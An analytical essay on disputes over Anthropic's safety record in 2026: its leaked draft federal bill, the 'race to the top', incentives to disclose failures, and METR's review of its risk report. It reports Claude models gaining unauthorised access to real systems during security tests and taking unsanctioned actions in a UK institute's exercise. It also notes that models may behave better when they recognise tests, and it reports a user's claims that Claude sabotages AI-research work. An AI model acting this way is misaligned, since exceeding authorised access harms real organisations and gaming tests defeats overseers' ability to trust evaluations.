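In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the bill as stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would have been better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that staff were still working out how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz quotes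 this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and objects that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would accept. By the end of November, Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

Critics who want faster development also accuse Anthropic of self-interest, but for the opposite reason. Palihapitiya and Sacks suspected it of wanting rules strict enough to keep competitors out, whereas the institute thinks the rules Anthropic asks for are too weak. A single bill can have both faults, for example if it burdens small developers and prevents states from restraining large ones, but the two sides would want opposite changes to it.

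### Anthropic's defence

The company's fullest defence came in October, before either statement, when Amodei answered a list of nine criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz summarises the exchange:

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips, has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, lets Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks and spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | These are ordinary business and began before he called for pacing |
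| It dropped its promise to pause and wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on using models internally | The company needs the flexibility |
| It told Congress that a misconfiguration explained its models' hacking, remarked that "you can't do safety from second place" and circulated the draft bill | It could have handled these better |

Calling the first group ordinary business does little to answer Calvin, who argues that a frontier developer's ordinary business itself creates the danger. Amodei's admission about the third group is more useful, especially on the hacking incidents. Anthropic had told Congress that the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals", but it later withdrew that conclusion.

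Amodei also listed steps that improved safety and lost Anthropic money or political support. They include backing California's law, filtering requests about biology very strictly, delaying Mythos, refusing some military uses of Claude, supporting export controls and not selling to companies based in China. The company has also given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei admits mistakes but says he is proud of the overall record. He also says a developer can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier.

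Except for export controls, which also hold back its competitors, these sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere. They are much weaker evidence that it is safe. A company can give up billions of dollars for safety and still impose a large risk if its models are powerful enough and its methods of controlling them are poor. Mowshowitz allows for both judgements when he writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

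After the November statements, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a more general answer, saying that the company had tried to create a race to the top by showing that careful development could succeed commercially. This claim is about Anthropic's influence on other developers and mostly doesn't address the criticism of its own conduct.

### Whether Anthropic had a safer course

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, focuses on what Anthropic could have done differently. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he describes AI companies' usual excuse that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. He is unsure whether that makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life, but he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything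 possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

By this standard, Soares thinks Amodei should be much plainer in public. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, the words Hubinger had used. Soares reports that Amodei instead turned to Coxon and insisted that Anthropic was not the main target of Coxon's concerns, which Coxon denied almost at once. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

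An honest answer would have been a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than stopping its research, so Soares has identified a safer course that was probably available. But he judges Anthropic's silence in one interview more harshly than its record deserves. Amodei had published his call for pacing that same month and invited evaluators into the company, both attempts to change the circumstances.

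The training delay also complicates the charge that Anthropic was racing as fast as it could. The company had quite possibly already postponed the run when the signatories condemned its race on 18 November, but it didn't disclose the delay until 30 November, so they couldn't have taken it into account. The delay shows that Anthropic could wait for a while without rivals agreeing to do the same, which weakens its argument that slowing down has to be a joint effort.

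### Why Anthropic and not Google

Google released another Gemini 4 model on the day the statements appeared, and the head of Google DeepMind later credited RSI for the lab's recovery. Neither the joint statement nor the institute's release criticises Google by name. The joint statement refers to Anthropic "and its rivals" racing towards superintelligence, then explains that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The signatories therefore single out Anthropic for its reputation and how it uses that reputation, and present no evidence that its models are more dangerous than Google's.

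Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". Some evidence supports this, since Anthropic had the highest-ranked model in November and METR estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed. But METR could make that estimate because Anthropic let it examine internal data, whereas Google's report of no significant speed-up came from Google itself. Giving outsiders access provides a company's critics with more material, as does publishing warnings.

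Two months earlier, on 28 September, the institute's policy director had called for pressure on AI companies in general to limit RSI immediately (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Anthropic's stock market listing probably explains much of the change in target. Both November statements appeared on the eve of the listing and mentioned it, and Tegmark asked potential investors to consider whether the return was worth the risk to their families.

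There is a reasonable case for criticising Anthropic's branding even if Google is equally dangerous, because a misleading reputation can itself do harm. Coxon changed employers because he thought Anthropic was safer. If researchers and customers choose Anthropic for the same reason and are wrong, the company gains talent and money it has not earned. Google promotes its safety record less and so misleads fewer people about it, but that does not make its models safer.

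Other critics reject Anthropic's reputation without sharing the fear of recursive self-improvement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the company has always focused too much on future catastrophes and neglected the harm existing chatbots do. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* lists misuse of Claude in fraud schemes, attempts to create malware and the theft of Mexican government data.

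### When caution gets a hostile label

Anthropic also attracts criticism when it limits access to a model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could find security flaws. Amodei counts this among the company's costly decisions, but critics could explain it as "doom marketing", which they had long accused Anthropic of. Bloomberg describes doom marketing as the company promoting its products as so good that they are bad.

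The danger was real, since Mythos Preview had found flaws in important software and succeeded in the British institute's simulated attack. Those results are reason enough for a cautious release, but they are also excellent publicity, so the decision could be both responsible and good marketing. It is harder to judge whether the decision left Anthropic worse off, because the company gave up sales but kept a powerful research tool from its rivals while its own staff used it.

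Some customers now accuse Anthropic of sabotage. In late November Pietro Schirano, a software developer, complained that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for machine learning research. He was so frustrated that he had built a tool to send such work to OpenAI and Google models instead. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company does not degrade Claude's answers about AI research while people are using it, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. These included work on kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips.

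Limiting those skills is a sensible precaution if the fear is that AI will speed up AI research everywhere. But it can look like sabotage to a researcher whose code comes out worse, especially if the researcher isn't told what the model cannot do. A clear refusal would at least let the researcher switch tools before wasting time. The limit would also raise a competitive concern if Anthropic's own researchers kept a version of the model with those skills, because it would slow down other people's AI research more than the company's own.

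Schirano wanted Claude to help more with AI research. Five days before his complaint, more than 100 people who wanted Claude to do less of that research had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

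## How labels change what developers do about safety

Calling a developer reckless can make its models safer only if the label affects something the company cares about, such as recruits, customers, penalties or new laws. Developers can respond by changing what they disclose, which of their rivals' practices they copy, what legislation they ask for and how much evidence they publish. Some of these changes reduce risk, but others only protect the company's reputation.

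### When admitting a failure pays

A company that reports a failure in its own systems is sure to face some criticism. It can avoid that criticism by keeping quiet, but if someone finds out, it has to answer for both the failure and the concealment.

In a simple model, a company decides whether to disclose a failure by comparing the average penalties for disclosure and silence. Let the penalty for an admitted failure be 1, counting fines, lost customers and bad press together. If outsiders discover a hidden failure with probability *p*, and concealment multiplies the penalty by *k*, the average penalty for silence is *p* × *k*. The company does better to disclose when *p* × *k* is above 1. As a hypothetical example, suppose concealment doubles the penalty. With a 30% chance of discovery, the average penalty for silence is 0.6, so the company does better to say nothing. With a 60% chance,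 the average penalty is 1.2, so it does better to disclose.

Audits raise *p* by adding another way for the failure to be discovered. Suppose an employee has a 30% chance of leaking it and an auditor has an independent 40% chance of finding it. Neither is enough alone when *k* is 2. Together they give a 58% chance of discovery (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), and the expected loss from silence is 1.16. A law that requires companies to report incidents also raises *p*, because employees who see a failure go unreported know their employer is breaking the law and have an authority to tell. If the law punishes silence, it also raises *k*. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, combined reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*.

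Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything, as Anthropic's hacking incidents show. On 30 July the company described three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

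When an outsider runs the test, the company cannot hide the result. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times, and on 4 August it reported that in nine runs the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. A company that dislikes this arrangement can withhold its next model from the tester. About a month after the institute's report, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, although nothing public shows that the report was the reason.

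Victims and independent researchers can also discover failures, but they may not know which developer is responsible. In October, the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled activity Transluce had earlier attributed to OpenAI, but the firm was not confident that OpenAI was responsible this time, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

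The rule covers only failures that the company knows about. A company that never searches its transcripts has no known failures to conceal, and if one comes out later it can plead ignorance, which usually brings a lighter penalty than a cover-up. Harsh penalties for concealment could therefore discourage companies from looking for failures. Audits avoid this problem better than reporting duties do, because the auditor searches for failures instead of relying on the company to do so.

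It is hard to tell whether developers have faced worse consequences for being honest. The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI does not settle the question, because their models had hacked real organisations, which gave the agency reason to investigate however open the companies had been about it.

Anthropic's August risk report is good evidence on the other side. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for security professionals, points out that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that screen requests about chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had once let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Three months later, investors valued the company at $1.3 trillion, though they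 may have cared more about its growth. Few people read a 186-page technical document, so being candid there is much less risky for a company than being candid on the evening news.

### The race to the top

In his second essay on pacing, from November 2026, Amodei describes three ways a good reputation is supposed to make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee all the companies better.

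The second route depends most directly on labels, because Amodei asks recruits to explain their choice to other companies, which shows those companies that their reputation has lost them recruits. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and often unannounced.

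He also says he does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe ...". But he admits that being ahead accelerates the field as well as giving Anthropic more influence. The company has spent six years trying to manage this tension, and he says it has done so imperfectly and with many mistakes.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the "race to the top" on safety, and that its rivals follow it in both races. This might be acceptable if the safety practices at "the top" were good enough to control superintelligence, but he thinks they are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example while in second place or tied for the lead.

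Amodei partly agrees with that last point. In a footnote he writes that the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". If a company in second place keeps most of its influence, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and lose little influence. The size of that loss is an empirical question, and Amodei's evidence for it is his own experience.

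Mowshowitz also argues that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever they think it values, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits. That error would usually be good for safety, but it would make the hiring mechanism fragile, since a rival could discover that recruits choose jobs mostly for the pay.

### Which practices have spread

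According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei noted in a 2025 newspaper article that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave independent researchers advanced access to their systems, though no federal law required it. Outside scrutiny has since extended to AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the danger from these agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

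Developers have been less likely to adopt or keep practices that require larger sacrifices. OpenAI accepted the Defense Department's terms on lawful use after Anthropic refused them. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has also stopped supporting chip export controls, which Anthropic still backs.

| Practice | Did it spread? | Main cost to a company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes, to OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months | Staff time |
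| Filtering requests about bioweapons | Yes, to some companies | Some refused or annoyed customers |
| Letting outsiders assess the use of internal agents | Yes, to at least four companies | Some secrecy |
| Promising to stop if a model is too dangerous | Yes, in the Seoul commitments of 2024, but Anthropic dropped its own promise in 2026 | Possibly the company's lead |
| Refusing lawful military uses | Not to OpenAI | Defence contracts |

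As more companies promised to stop, none expected to have to keep that promise soon. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period will be a better test because it is a small burden every time, but the company announced it only on 30 November.

These practices may have spread for reasons other than reputation. The Seoul commitments came out of a summit organised by governments, and companies may also copy a practice because they expect it to become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that this expectation is reasonable. Among American state bills on frontier AI, the strictest failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

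This finding means that the race to the top can also work through legislation, without depending on recruits or customers. Legislators learn from a voluntary practice that a rule is workable, and the law they pass then binds even companies that don't care about their reputation. Developers therefore also influence how strict the law becomes. If legislators require only what companies already do, a practice that Anthropic abandons, such as its promise to pause, is less likely to become compulsory for anyone.

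### Warnings and regulatory capture

Developers also influence the law directly by lobbying. Critics such as Sacks see safety warnings as a bid for rules that a large company can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. The usual reply is that a company may sincerely want rules because they would bind its competitors too. One of the researchers behind the economic model of the AGI race says in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

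Both explanations predict that companies will ask for regulation, so telling them apart depends on which rules the companies request. A company that wants relief from competitive pressure would likely ask for rules that its strongest rivals cannot evade, while one that wants regulatory capture would likely ask for rules that burden others or protect itself.

Anthropic's public proposals fit the first description fairly well. In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to airliners and set out an earlier version of his November proposals to require testing and let the government block models. The tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies.

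### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October was much more lenient toward developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

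Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Both require outside evaluation, and both would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's. They differ in three main ways:

- Evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, which set no standards or licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
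- Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

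Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

These terms count against the innocent explanation of Anthropic's lobbying. Common rules relieve a careful company of pressure to hurry only if it can count on its rivals to obey them. If each developer can choose a lenient evaluator and the government can rarely stop a model, that pressure is nearly as strong as before. The draft also fits the usual version of the capture charge poorly, since it mostly protected large developers from the government, and weak rules would do little to keep small competitors out.

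Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote it that way because the executive branch had targeted the company. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk. According to the American Action Forum, the White House had also used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models, and the company withdrew the models for all users to comply. A developer with that history might well want officials to have to go through a judge before restricting its models. If Hashim is right, the government's hostile labels led a company that favours regulation to propose weaker regulation.

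Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a similar but more general reason, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He added that the damage threshold came directly from California law and that the draft did not change export controls or other national security powers. The draft would therefore not have prevented the order against Mythos and Fable 5, which weakens Hashim's explanation somewhat. Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

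Anthropic's reputation for safety then made the draft harder to defend. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" on the defensive. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state law. Amodei's November proposals were also stricter than the draft on evaluators and state law. The criticism may not have caused all of that change, since Anthropic was already working out how to turn his September essay into policy. But a company without a reputation for safety would have had less to lose by ignoring its critics.

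Rivals' actions are less revealing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. If Anthropic had wanted regulation only to gain an advantage over OpenAI, OpenAI would probably have resisted federal rules altogether. Its support is consistent with the idea that common rules relieve everyone, but it is equally consistent with two large companies wanting rules that suit large companies.

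Other bills have raised the same difficulty about state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Newsquawk, a financial news service, carried a report that a Senate proposal by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar was on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic could have wanted either a stronger bill or a weaker one.

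### An outside check on a "low" risk

Developers also label their own models. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with four claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the faults it knows about should do little harm, and that severe unknown faults affecting a model's behaviour everywhere are very unlikely. It also argues that if a model did have dangerous faults, monitoring and other safeguards would have some chance of preventing a catastrophe. The report lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes and behave better during them.

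METR's researchers agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

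A reviewer can accept a company's conclusion and still find the support for it inadequate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a reviewer who knows only how limited the models are puts the chance that they are dangerous at 10%. The company's assessment would rate 90% of safe models "low", but also 60% of dangerous ones, so a "low" rating reduces the chance of danger only to about 7%. If the assessment rated just 10% of dangerous models "low", the same rating would reduce the chance to about 1%. In the first case, the reviewer still thinks the models are probably safe but has learned little from the assessment.

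The distinction matters more as models improve. A safety claim that depends on limited capability stops being valid once models become capable enough, whereas one that depends on good alignment or monitoring might still hold. Someone could quote only the first half of METR's verdict to call the company responsible, or only the second half to call it reckless.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publishing.

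*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

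The October review came out a month after Gyges wrote, and its criticism is too severe to come from an evaluator that simply protects its friends. Anthropic had also prepared revisions in response to METR's earlier review of the February report. But friendship can affect which questions a reviewer thinks to ask, and outsiders couldn't see that in the published result.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR obtained somewhat better terms for the two assessments it published on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much Anthropic removed from the larger assessment, but METR could not make the company publish what it had removed.
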